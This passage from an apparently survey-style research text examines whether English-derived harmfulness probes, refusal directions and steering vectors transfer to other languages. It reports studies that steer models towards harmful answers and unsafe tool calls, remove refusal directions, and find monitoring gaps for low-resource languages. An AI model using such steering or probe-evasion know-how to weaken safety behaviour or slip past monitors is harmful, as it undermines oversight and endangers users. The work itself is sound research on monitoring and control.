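This may have happened with Swahili in Mistral. Oppong and colleagues' English logistic-regression probe often gave harmful Swahili prompts a high probability of being unsafe, even though the English and Swahili directions had a negative cosine similarity. A language offset that raised the score of every Swahili prompt could have the same effect. The probe's scores for safe Swahili prompts would show which explanation is right, but Oppong and colleagues report scores only for harmful ones.

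A difference-of-means probe cannot succeed in this way, because if its direction has a negative cosine with the other language's direction, harmful texts score lower on average than harmless ones. Yet in Qwen2.5 7B, Aziz and colleagues' difference-of-means direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in Amharic and Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative cosines for literal translations in both languages in the same model. Aziz and colleagues used a different layer and a direction pooled from ten languages, which may account for some of the disagreement. But they also translated the same harmless prompts into every language, which is probably the more important difference.

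### Angles and behaviour

How a model responds to a direction depends on what the later layers do with each component of the activation, so the angle between two directions does not determine how the model will respond to them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy at different points in the training of OLMo 3 7B. The earliest directions had cosines of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but still changed the finished chat model's behaviour when added to it. Directions from later in training generally had larger effects, so the angle was still informative.

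Yoo and colleagues' own steering experiment gave a similar result. In nine languages, they steered Qwen away from the assistant persona while it responded to harmful requests. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points on average. This difference is meaningful because steering at one of the tested strengths raised the rate by only 6.6 points, from 51.1% to 57.7%. When they steered strongly towards the assistant persona, the two kinds of direction reduced harmful answers by similar amounts.

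A low cosine between two languages' directions may also occur at only one layer. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the Bashkir refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30 of Qwen2.5 14B but more similar to it at layers 35 to 40.

A better match with English does not necessarily mean more refusals. Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with one of a list of standard refusal phrases. The average probability across models was 3.6% for literal Hausa prompts and 0.2% for literal Swahili ones, although Hausa retained almost none of the English direction in any model and Swahili in Llama retained the most. Both probabilities are very low, and the list would miss refusals worded differently or written in another language.

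## Steering other languages with English vectors

Researchers add an English-derived direction to a model's activations while it works in another language to test whether the direction changes what the model writes, which cosines and probe scores don't show. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early experiment in which persona vectors optimised on English data for Llama 2 also steered a version of Llama 2 with extra training in Chinese, even when the prompts were in Chinese. Later experiments suggest that English vectors often work well in languages with plenty of web text and less well in others. It is harder to tell whether the English direction is wrong for those languages or whether the model is hard to steer in them with any vector.

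### What to compare the steered output with

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one gives the effect of the English vector. Comparing that effect with the effect of a vector from the target language shows how much survives the change of language:

retained effect = (rate with English vector − unsteered rate) / (rate with target-language vector − unsteered rate)

If a model uses an idiom in 5% of its Thai texts without steering, 15% with an English idiom vector and 25% with a Thai one, the English vector has half the effect of the Thai vector. If neither vector had an effect, this ratio would be meaningless, and the English vector's failure would be weak evidence against transfer.

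Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much the output changes just from disturbing the activations. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) includes this comparison, although its vectors represent whole languages instead of concepts. Models scored 65.9 on average with the target language's own vector and 63.6 with a vector from the most similar language, which was only 1.2 points above the 62.4 they scored with random vectors.

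### Sentiment

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues made an English sentiment vector from individual words. They subtracted the mean activation for words that people had rated very negative from the mean for words rated very positive. They made a second vector by pooling the English word list with machine translations of it into ten other languages. The translated words kept their English ratings.

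Laurent and colleagues added each vector to three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model continued 1,000 neutral sentences per language, once with steering towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4.1 classified the text as having the intended sentiment and a separate classifier identified it as being in the right language. The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, in percent.

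| Target language | Success, pooled vector | Success, English vector | Right sentiment, English vector | Right language, English vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 99.8 |
| German | 90.5 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| Chinese | 86.2 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Indonesian | 82.0 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Icelandic | 66.8 | 62.3 | 63.8 | 97.6 |
| Basque | 60.7 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 96.0 |
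| Hausa | 58.9 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 90.0 |
| Javanese | 37.9 | 37.8 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Sundanese | 27.2 | 25.6 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

The English vector was much less successful in Hausa and Sundanese than in German. In Hausa, Gemma usually wrote in Hausa but often missed the intended sentiment. In Sundanese, it got the sentiment right almost as often as in Hausa, but about half the texts were in another language. Laurent and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model stays in Sundanese, so steering may not have caused all the switching. In Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the English vector succeeded less than 10% of the time in both languages.

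The effect of steering depended on which entries in the model's activations were changed. In a smaller test in Hausa, Laurent and colleagues changed the entries that best distinguished positive from negative words, and the pooled vector produced the intended sentiment in 66% of 100 attempts. When they changed a random selection of entries in the same layers instead, the rate was 17%.

Pooling helped most in Icelandic, Basque and Hausa, but a better direction explains at most part of the benefit. In Hausa, Laurent and colleagues gave the English vector the same length, strength, layers and activation entries as the pooled one. This raised its success rate from 54.6% to 56.5%, and the remaining gap to the pooled vector's 58.9% was not statistically significant. The pooled vector still had a small but significant advantage when they counted only sentiment (64.4% against 61.4%). For Chinese in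 Qwen, pooling lowered the success rate from 53.4% to 48.0%.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training SAEs on multilingual text. Steering the output language of Gemma 2 9B with these SAEs gave better translations and summaries than steering with SAEs trained only on English.

Laurent and colleagues found that English vectors work less well in Hausa and Sundanese. They never steered with a vector derived from either language alone, so their results don't show how much of the loss such a vector would recover.

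### Figurative language

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, compared vectors from other languages with vectors from the target language. They tested four figures of speech (metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm) in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Each vector was the mean activation on figurative texts minus the mean activation on plain image captions in the same language. The researchers then prompted four models to continue other captions and used a DeepSeek model to judge whether the text contained the intended figure of speech.

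Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech, vectors from another language raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm. In most languages, random vectors of the same strength hardly changed the rate. The table shows percentage rates, averaged over the available figures of speech, for German, one of the most responsive target languages, and Bengali, the least responsive.

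| Target and model | Unsteered | Vectors from other languages | Target language's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, Qwen3 8B | 7.8 | 27.2 | 20.2 |
| German, Qwen3 32B | 8.9 | 28.7 | 28.3 |
| German, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| German, Ministral 3 8B | 24.4 | 36.0 | 32.5 |
| Bengali, Qwen3 8B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Bengali, Qwen3 32B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Bengali, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
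| Bengali, Ministral 3 8B | 8.3 | 13.3 | 20.6 |

In Qwen3 8B and Llama, even the Bengali vectors had little effect on Bengali text, so poor transfer is not the main reason for the weak results there. When prompted to use a particular figure of speech, Qwen3 8B did so in only 20.8% of Bengali texts, compared with 65.7% of German texts. The Bengali vectors worked much better in Qwen3 32B and Ministral, but vectors from other languages retained only 21% and 41% of their effect, so transfer is weak in these models.

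These averages combine all the source languages, and English was among the weaker ones. For metaphor, idiom and irony, English vectors raised the rate in other languages by 3.8 to 9.4 points, depending on the model, while Bengali vectors raised it by 4.7 to 22.6. The comparison slightly favours Bengali because its average leaves out Bengali as a target. This explains little of the gap in Qwen3 8B, where English vectors average 7.2 points and Bengali vectors 22.6. Even if the English vectors had removed every figure of speech from the Bengali texts, their average in the other four languages would be at most 9.4. A language can evidently be a good source of vectors but a poor target for them. *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports another asymmetry, for a malicious persona.

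The examples used to build the vectors may explain some of these differences. Figurative texts from news articles or social media differ from image captions in many ways besides metaphor. In a small test on Qwen3 8B, Liu and colleagues instead used pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences with roughly the same meaning. The table shows how often the model then wrote a metaphor when given 100 prompts per language.

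| Source of vector | Target | Unsteered | Vector from captions | Vector from matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Chinese | 49% | 77% | 83% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 49% | 90% | 86% |
| English | English | 30% | 66% | 76% |
| Chinese | English | 30% | 84% | 83% |

The English vector had 68% of the Chinese vector's effect on Chinese text with captions and 92% with matched pairs. The samples are small, but better-matched examples appear to make the two vectors' effects more similar.

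For each target language, Liu and colleagues also averaged the vectors from the other languages to estimate c, the shared part of a concept direction. This average worked at least as well as the target language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. The part of the target language's vector perpendicular to the average, which roughly corresponds to the language-specific part r_ℓ, always worked worse than the full vector, even at the same length.

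The shared part isn't specific to one figure of speech, though. On English and Chinese prompts, the average vector for the intended figure raised that figure's rate from 16.1% to 25.3%, while an average of vectors for the other figures raised it to 22.8%. In Llama and Ministral, the two vectors worked about equally well. Much of what transfers may therefore be a general literary or informal style.

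### Reasoning

An intervention can also replace part of an activation with a prediction instead of adding a fixed vector. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Models often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible, or reject a valid one because its conclusion is absurd.

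Maraia and colleagues paired English syllogisms with versions in which letters replaced the content words. They trained small neural networks, which they call Abstractors, to take the activation for an ordinary syllogism and predict one for an abstract syllogism of the same validity. While the model reads a new syllogism, the method mixes the prediction ĥ into the activation at several middle layers:

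h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ

The strength α rises over the course of the prompt to a maximum, which Maraia and colleagues chose for each model using English data. They measured performance by multiplying accuracy by one minus the belief bias, which is the difference in accuracy between arguments where plausibility agrees with validity and those where it doesn't. The table gives percentages averaged over six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

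| Test languages | Unsteered | With English-trained Abstractors |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

The gain was almost as large in the six high-resource languages as in English, but less than half as large in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Guessing gives a score of 50, because it produces 50% accuracy with no belief bias. The unsteered models score higher in these three languages than in French or German, probably because they are closer to guessing, not because they reason better. Even with steering, Mistral 7B remained close to guessing in the three languages, at 53.0.

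Fine-tuning, presumably on the same English data, gave a similar pattern. Maraia and colleagues report slightly lower averages for fine-tuning than for steering outside English, but they fine-tuned only three of the models for those languages. For those three models, fine-tuning scored 66.9 in the low-resource languages and steering scored 63.8. The shortfall in these languages is therefore not specific to steering, and the models may understand the Telugu and Swahili arguments less well.

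An Abstractor also has to make a prediction from target-language activations before it can steer. If a language offset moves Telugu activations outside the range of the Abstractor's English training data, that prediction may be wrong. A fixed vector avoids this problem because it is the same for every input.

### Harmful tool calls

Language models can act through tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software, such as a command to filter job applications. A model may refuse a harmful request in its written answer and still make the tool call. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that control these calls in Qwen3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

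They sampled four responses to each request in five languages and recorded the fraction that contained an unsafe call. For each language, they took a weighted average of the activations at the end of the requests, with positive weights for requests whose fraction was above average and negative weights for the rest. They added the resulting direction to increase unsafe calls or subtracted it to reduce them, and tested each language's direction in all five languages.

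In Qwen, adding a direction from another language increased unsafe calls by 63.7 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 59.4 points from a language's own direction. In Llama, another language's direction increased them by 13.8 points, 57% of the 24.3-point increase from a language's own. Subtracting another language's direction in Llama reduced unsafe calls by 20.0 points, 45% of the 44.4-point reduction from a language's own. Directions from other languages raised or lowered the rate by only about 5 or 6 points in Ministral, where Bonás and colleagues had to keep the strength low to avoid harming ordinary tool use.

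Qwen's average is a poor guide to how well English vectors transfer. Its weakest transfer was from English to Spanish, with an increase of 20.0 points, and its strongest was from Spanish to Portuguese, with 87.4 points. In Llama, directions from other languages reduced unsafe calls in Hindi by just 5.4 points, compared with 39.6 for Hindi's own direction. An English direction alone could therefore give much less control in some languages than the averages suggest.

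Random directions barely changed behaviour in the larger models that Bonás and colleagues also tested. But in Llama 3.1 70B, a stricter control, a direction computed from shuffled labels, increased unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the 27.5 points from a direction transferred from the 8B model. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and unsafe calls, but the resulting direction is still a combination of real activations, so it may disturb the model more than a random direction does. The transferred direction would need to have a larger effect than the shuffled one to show that its effect comes from the labels.

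### Refusals and ceiling effects

Ivanova added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5 14B while it responded to harmful requests in three low-resource languages. The share of requests the model complied with fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that the English direction can impose refusals only to a limited extent in Bashkir and Tajik, and describes the effect as weakest in Tajik.

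The direction reduced compliance most in Tajik (49 percentage points) and least in Belarusian (23 points), where compliance was only 24% to begin with. As a share of original compliance, however, the reduction was largest in Belarusian, at 96%, compared with 53% in each of the other two languages.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), allow for these limits. If steering shifts the model's tendency to comply by a fixed amount on this scale, p changes most near 0.5 and little near 0 or 1. Steering reduced the log-odds of compliance by 3.4 in Belarusian, 2.7 in Tajik and 2.4 in Bashkir. If the reduction had been 3.4 in all three languages, compliance would have fallen to 0.27 in Tajik and 0.19 in Bashkir. The English direction was therefore somewhat weaker in Tajik and Bashkir, but part of the remaining compliance is due to higher compliance before steering. The Belarusian estimate is imprecise because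 it depends on the few requests that the model still answered.

Removing English refusal directions had more effect in Bashkir and Tajik than removing those languages' own directions, so a vector from the target language isn't always the best.

A steered model might comply less because it refuses everything or writes nonsense, so lower compliance doesn't show that the model still works normally. *BabelSteering* (Stein, Meier and colleagues, 2026) applies English refusal vectors to eight languages and, according to Bonás and colleagues, also measures refusals of harmless requests and general task performance.

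### Layers, strengths and activation lengths

The experiments differ in how the researchers chose where and how strongly to steer, which makes their effects hard to compare.

| Study | Layers | How the researchers set the strength | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent and colleagues | All, the best half or the best five, by success in each target language | Tuned on 50 separate prompts | Pooled vector, random activation entries |
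| Liu and colleagues | One per model (14, 15, 19 or 35) | Same fraction of typical activation length in each target language | Target-language and random vectors |
| Maraia and colleagues | Several middle layers | Tuned on English | Fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting |
| Bonás and colleagues | One per model (18, 21 or 26) | Tuned per model on separate requests, then fixed for all languages | Target-language, random and shuffled-label vectors |
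| Ivanova | Refusal direction from layer 30 | Procedure of Wang and colleagues | Unsteered model |

A strength tuned on English can be too weak or too strong in another language. An auditor with only English data has to use it anyway, just as they have to choose the layer using English. But to test whether two languages share a direction, researchers should try a range of strengths for both the English and the target-language vector and compare the two at their best strengths. Laurent and colleagues' method is more favorable to English vectors, because they picked the most successful of three sets of layers after seeing the results in each target language.

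The same vector can also disturb activations more in one language than in another. Models rescale activations before each layer's computation, so the length of an added vector matters mainly relative to the length of the activation. For example, a vector of length 20 is 20% as long as an English activation of length 100, but 29% as long as a Hausa activation of length 70. This is a realistic concern because Yoo and colleagues found that activations tend to be longer in languages with more web text. Liu and colleagues dealt with it by scaling every vector to the typical activation length in the target language.

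Laurent and colleagues think a mismatch in scale explains why strong English vectors made their models produce repetitive nonsense in Javanese. They argue that low-resource languages occupy a more compact region of activation space, and that a long English vector pushes activations out of it. Their evidence is that the Javanese sentiment vector is much shorter than the English one. But this length measures the distance between the average positive and negative words, not how widely Javanese activations spread or how long they are. The explanation is plausible, but measuring the activations directly would test it better.

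### Fluency and judging

Steering often makes text less coherent. Liu and colleagues report that in Qwen3 8B, vectors from other languages increased the share of texts with low coherence from 1.5% to 20.9%. Counting only coherent texts as successes still leaves an average gain of 9.4 points, down from 11.4. At twice the strength, an English metaphor vector made 70% of the English texts incoherent, and metaphors were less common than at the original strength. A researcher who reports only the target behaviour could miss this damage. Output can also switch to English, which Laurent and colleagues' language check at least detects.

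The automatic judges are also less reliable in some languages. On texts with known labels, Liu and colleagues' judge had F1 scores of 76% to 87% in Bengali and 86% to 99.5% in the other languages. Suppose a judge correctly identifies a share s of the metaphors and wrongly reports one in a share f of the other texts. If the true rate of metaphors is p, the judge reports a rate of

sp + f(1 − p)

When steering changes p, the reported rate changes by (s − f) times as much. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a true increase of 20 points appears as 18. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.20, it appears as 12. A judge that is weaker in Bengali than in English can therefore make an equally effective vector look worse in Bengali. The retained effect doesn't have this problem, because s − f cancels from its numerator and denominator.

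This cancellation works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for steered and unsteered text. Steering can produce odd or broken sentences, which may be harder to judge. A native speaker checked 150 of GPT-4.1's sentiment labels for Laurent and colleagues' Javanese texts. The speaker agreed with 92% of the negative labels but only 72% of the positive ones, and half of the texts wrongly labelled positive were negative. In a similar check on English, agreement was 94% for negative labels and 100% for positive ones. Some of the apparent successes in steering Javanese towards positive sentiment are therefore probably labelling errors.

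Judging harmful behaviour can be even less certain. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated reduction in unsafe tool calls ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which model judged them, and Bonás and colleagues had no human labels to check which estimate was most accurate.

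## Removing the language component from probes and steering vectors

English probes can misclassify texts in other languages because of a language offset, and steered models sometimes switch to English. Removing language information from the activations or the steering vector might fix both problems. The available corrections work well when a language shifts a probe's scores. They are less reliable when the concept's direction differs between languages, and they cannot restore a signal that the model barely represents.

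### How much language identity a steering vector carries

A vector built from English contrast pairs should contain little information about language, because anything common to all the English texts cancels in the subtraction. One way to check is to measure how much of the vector v lies along directions that separate languages. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the share of v's squared length inside their subspace is

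share = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

Even a random vector has some overlap. With ten directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5 7B, its expected share is 10/3,584, or 0.28%.

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) made a simpler version of this comparison in four Llama and Qwen models. They computed the difference between the mean activations for English sentences and for sentences in each of nine languages. They then compared the average of these language vectors with two vectors from English prompts, one for complying with harmful requests and one for brevity. The cosines were close to zero at all depths, except for a slight overlap between language and brevity in late layers, which was larger for languages that need more tokens. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap partly reflects text length.

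This is good evidence that directions computed from balanced English pairs mostly exclude the language component. However, the language vectors diverged from one another in later layers, so their average could miss an overlap with one language. Projecting onto a subspace that covers all the languages would be a stricter test.

A small cosine can also matter if the steering is strong. Suppose the English and Thai means are 10 units apart and a steering vector of length 20 has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction from Thai to English. Adding the vector moves a Thai activation 2 units towards English, a fifth of the distance between the means.

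The other test is whether steering changes the language of the model's output. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, steered Gemma 2 9B towards formal or informal writing in nine languages, using a vector made from SAE features that respond to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. About 90% of the completions stayed in the intended language, and most of the others switched to English. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) compares steered with unsteered output and reports more reassuring results. Steering with features from high-resource languages changed the proportion of text in the target language by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of 40 settings.

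A steered model may switch to English because the vector contains English identity, or because the model is already biased towards English and almost any disturbance makes a switch more likely. *Steering the Language Axis* reports a stronger pull towards English than towards the other language when researchers steer the output between the two. A fair test therefore needs to compare the vector with a random vector as well as with no steering.

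The output test is also more sensitive to some languages than others. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering vectors made from the differences between languages' mean activations, across 32 languages. Its score combines how often the output is in the intended language and how relevant the output is. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors averaged 84.5 out of 100, while English instructions to answer in the intended language averaged 67.7. The vectors scored 95.9 for English but 32.9 for Georgian, 15.6 for Maltese and 8.5 for Tibetan. The output test would therefore probably reveal a strong push towards English, but it could miss a similar push towards Maltese.

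### How examples let language in

Language enters a difference of means when the positive and negative examples contain different proportions of each language. If a share p⁺ of the positive examples and p⁻ of the negative ones are Thai, and the rest are English, then

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = concept difference + (p⁺ − p⁻)o_th

where o_th is the Thai offset. Suppose 20% of the harmful examples and 50% of the harmless ones are Thai. The resulting "harmfulness" vector contains 0.3 of the distance from Thai to English. If the offset has length 10 and the concept difference is perpendicular to it with length 4, the language part has length 3 and the whole vector has length 5. Its cosine with the direction towards English is 3/5, or 0.6.

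Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, show how strongly such a vector can affect the output. They compared prompts asking Gemma 3 4B to translate passages into English with prompts asking for the same passages in another language, then added the difference between the mean activations at the last prompt token. Near the middle of the model, this moved the output towards the English translation about as much as copying the activation from the English run. Across six language pairs and four versions of the intervention, 68% to 94% of outputs were in English.

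Completions can introduce the same imbalance. If a model refuses harmful Thai requests in English but answers harmless ones in Thai, activations recorded during its responses differ in language as well as in refusal. The difference of means then includes the whole offset between the two languages.

If all the completions are English, the offset cancels, but the vector can still make English words more likely. A refusal might start with "Sorry" and an acceptance with "Sure". Late-layer activations partly represent the next word, so the difference between these words remains in the vector after the subtraction. Adding the vector could then push a Thai answer towards "Sorry", even if the vector barely overlaps with the directions that separate the languages' mean activations. To test this explanation, one could compare vectors recorded before the answer begins with vectors recorded during it.

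Two observations make the explanation plausible. First, some of the SAE features that Kialy and colleagues identified from Hebrew or Russian slang still made English words more likely, so a vector can favour English even without English training examples. Second, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that Qwen3-32B often answered in English when an English jailbreak prompt preceded a request in another language, so the researchers translated the prompt.

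### Subtracting each language's mean

The simplest correction moves each language's mean activation onto the English mean:

h′ = h − μ_th + μ_en

For a fixed linear probe, this is equivalent to choosing a new threshold for Thai, so AUROC within Thai does not change. Unlike ordinary recalibration, it doesn't require labelled Thai examples.

Mean activations from unrelated texts can differ in topic as well as language, so researchers often use translations of the same text. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) starts with text translated into many languages and averages the activations in each language. It then averages those means across languages to estimate the shared content, and subtracts this estimate from each language's mean. Subtracting the same vector from the Thai and English means doesn't change the difference between them, so this step matters only when researchers want a separate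 vector for each language.

The choice of text still affects how well language vectors work. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* reports that they raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 63.5% to 67.9% when the vectors and steering settings came from part of the same benchmark, and to 65.9% when both came from another mathematics dataset. The language difference evidently carried over between datasets, but with only a little over half the benefit.

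This correction takes less data for a probe than for a steering method, because only the average score has to be estimated, not the whole mean vector. In the worked example, where scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 50 harmful and 50 harmless Thai texts has a standard error of 0.1. A threshold error of that size would change the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 1.8% or 2.9%, depending on its direction.

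### When most of the texts are harmless

Someone has to label texts before an auditor can assemble a sample of 50 harmful and 50 harmless ones. If the auditor averages ordinary traffic instead, most of the texts will be harmless, which makes the correction inaccurate.

Take the worked example again, with harmful texts averaging +2, harmless ones −2 and a threshold of 0. To isolate the effect of class balance, suppose that Thai has no offset. If 90% of the traffic is harmless, the mean score is

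0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6

Subtracting this mean raises every score by 1.6. Harmless texts now average −0.4 and harmful ones +3.6, so the probe flags Φ(−0.4), or 34%, of harmless texts. In 1,000 texts, false alarms rise from about 21 to 310, while correct detections rise only from about 98 to 100.

More generally, if a share q of the texts is harmful, subtracting the mean gives harmless texts an average score of −4q, which equals the intended −2 only when q is one half. If all the texts are harmless, their average becomes 0 and the probe flags half of them. A real Thai offset does not change these results, because the subtraction removes it along with the effect of class balance. AUROC also stays the same, so it does not reveal the problem.

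The error disappears if the English and Thai texts used to compute the means have the same proportion of harmful examples. With 90% harmless texts in both languages, both means include the same −1.6, and moving the Thai mean onto the English one cancels it. Using translations of the same texts keeps the proportions equal. Neutral text, such as news in both languages, also avoids the error, but its language offset may differ from the offset in users' prompts. Differences in topic cause the same kind of error if the probe responds to topic.

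### Removing a language subspace

Another correction removes the directions that separate languages, instead of moving the means one language at a time:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

For a linear probe, this is equivalent to replacing w with w − UUᵀw. The probe's output then doesn't depend on the removed directions, so the auditor doesn't need to know the language of each input. The same formula removes language directions from a steering vector.

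The correction also removes any part of the concept that lies in the language subspace. Suppose a probe points along its concept direction and noise is equal in all directions. If 10% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector w lies in the subspace, the corrected probe keeps √0.9, or about 95%, of its separation. The loss would be larger for a concept that overlaps more with the subspace.

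In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested how completely this method removes language. They used 7,500 mathematics problems in English and machine translations into ten other languages. They built one subspace from the differences between the language means and another from the directions along which activations most often varied between translations of the same problem. They then tested both subspaces on 250 simpler problems that professional translators had put into the same languages.

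Ten directions captured only a small share of the differences between translations. The share was lowest between 51% and 67% of the way through each model, where it ranged from 24.0% to 44.8% for the first method and from 29.6% to 46.2% for the second. English probes often transfer best at similar depths, so subspace removal may be least complete where researchers most want to use it. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 100 in Qwen2.5 7B raised the share from 47.9% to 74.0% on unseen problems from the original dataset, but removing more directions also increases the risk of removing the concept itself.

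Punglia and colleagues next tested whether a linear classifier could still identify the language. A frozen classifier is trained on the original activations and tested on the edited ones, while a retrained classifier is trained and tested on edited activations. The table shows accuracy after removing ten directions at one layer per model. Before removal, every classifier identified all 11 languages with 100% accuracy, compared with about 9% for guessing.

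| Model | Frozen, language-mean directions removed | Frozen, high-variance directions removed | Retrained, language-mean directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

Retraining the classifier restored perfect accuracy, so the frozen classifier's failure did not show that the removal had succeeded. In three models, removing directions of high overall variance, chosen without using language information, impaired the frozen classifier similarly. In R1-Distill, even the frozen classifier kept working, so it must have relied mainly on other directions.

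A single direction can be enough to identify a language even when many other directions also carry that information. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reports accuracies of 0.96 to 1.00 for distinguishing pairs of languages using one direction at the final layer of two small models.

The retrained classifier's result also suggests that language means vary with the text. Removing all ten directions between the 11 language means makes those means equal on the original problems. Logistic regression cannot learn to distinguish groups with equal means, apart from chance differences in a sample. It still identified the languages almost perfectly on the new problems, so their means there must have differed in directions other than the ten removed.

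For a concept probe to work across languages, only its own score must not shift with the language, which is much easier to achieve than removing all language information from the activations. To find out whether a corrected harmfulness probe works in Thai, researchers would have to test its scores on Thai text, because the frozen and retrained classifiers only measure how completely the subspace captures language.

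Removing language from the model's own computation can affect its answers. Punglia and colleagues weakened the language directions in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B and strengthened them near the output. Their most accurate version raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but lowered the share of answers in the right language from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Editing only one direction instead raised that share to 64.2%, although they chose this version from 37 using the same test problems. An auditor can avoid affecting the answers by editing only the copy of the activation that the probe reads.

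Averaging steering vectors from several languages also reduces their language-specific parts, but some of those parts are useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the language-specific part of the target language's vector still increased the use of the intended figure of speech in 52 of 88 combinations of model, language and figure of speech.

### Learning a map between languages

A linear map can correct rotation and stretching as well as an offset. Suppose each row of X_th is the activation for a Thai text and the same row of X_en is the activation for its English translation. Least squares finds the matrix W that makes X_thW as close as possible to X_en:

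W = X_th⁺X_en

where X_th⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest matrix when several fit equally well. The auditor multiplies a new Thai activation by W and then applies the English probe.

This procedure is closer to training a Thai probe than it first appears. If w contains the English probe's weights, the combined weights for Thai activations are

Ww = X_th⁺(X_enw)

X_en w gives the English probe's scores on the English texts, up to the constant b. The combined weights are therefore the least-squares weights for a Thai probe trained to reproduce those scores from the Thai translations. The method needs no Thai labels because the English probe's scores serve as the training targets. Good performance shows that Thai activations contain the information the probe detects, but not that the two languages' representations differ only by a rotation.

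### The knowledge-boundary study

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Chenghao Xiao, Hou Pong Chan and colleagues compared mean subtraction with linear maps. They trained probes to detect questions based on a false premise, such as when Google released ChatGPT. For each question in an English benchmark, annotators wrote a version whose premise was true if the original's was false, and vice versa. GPT-4o then translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations.

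The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Qwen2.5 14B and 72B. Xiao and colleagues trained a linear probe for each language at every layer, using the activation at the last token of the question. They then measured each probe's accuracy in all eight languages.

In Qwen2.5 7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Even at layer 19, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. Khmer was the hardest target for probes trained on every other language, but probes trained on Khmer performed consistently across languages. In Llama, transfer peaked closer to the middle of the model, and in both model families it worsened again in the last layers.

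Mean subtraction improved transfer considerably in the early layers. The table shows accuracy in a smaller experiment with English, Thai and Chinese. The matched means came from about 480 pairs of translated questions, and the unmatched means from about 7,000 separately written questions per language.

| Layer | No correction | Means from translations | Means from separate texts |
|---|---|---|---|
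| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

The gain at layer 4 must come from correcting misplaced thresholds, because mean subtraction only moves a linear probe's threshold. The uncorrected probes looked almost useless there, but they already ranked questions well enough to reach about 76% accuracy once the threshold was moved. Misplaced thresholds may therefore explain some of the poor early-layer transfer in studies that report accuracy. The results at layers 17 and 18 provide little evidence about whether separate texts can adequately replace translations, because there was little left for either correction to improve.

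Token position also mattered. In a comparison by Xiao and colleagues, probes on the last token averaged 86.8% in the language they were trained on and 84.0% in others. Averaging activations over all tokens instead lowered these figures to 86.1% and 79.5%, a much larger drop in the other languages.

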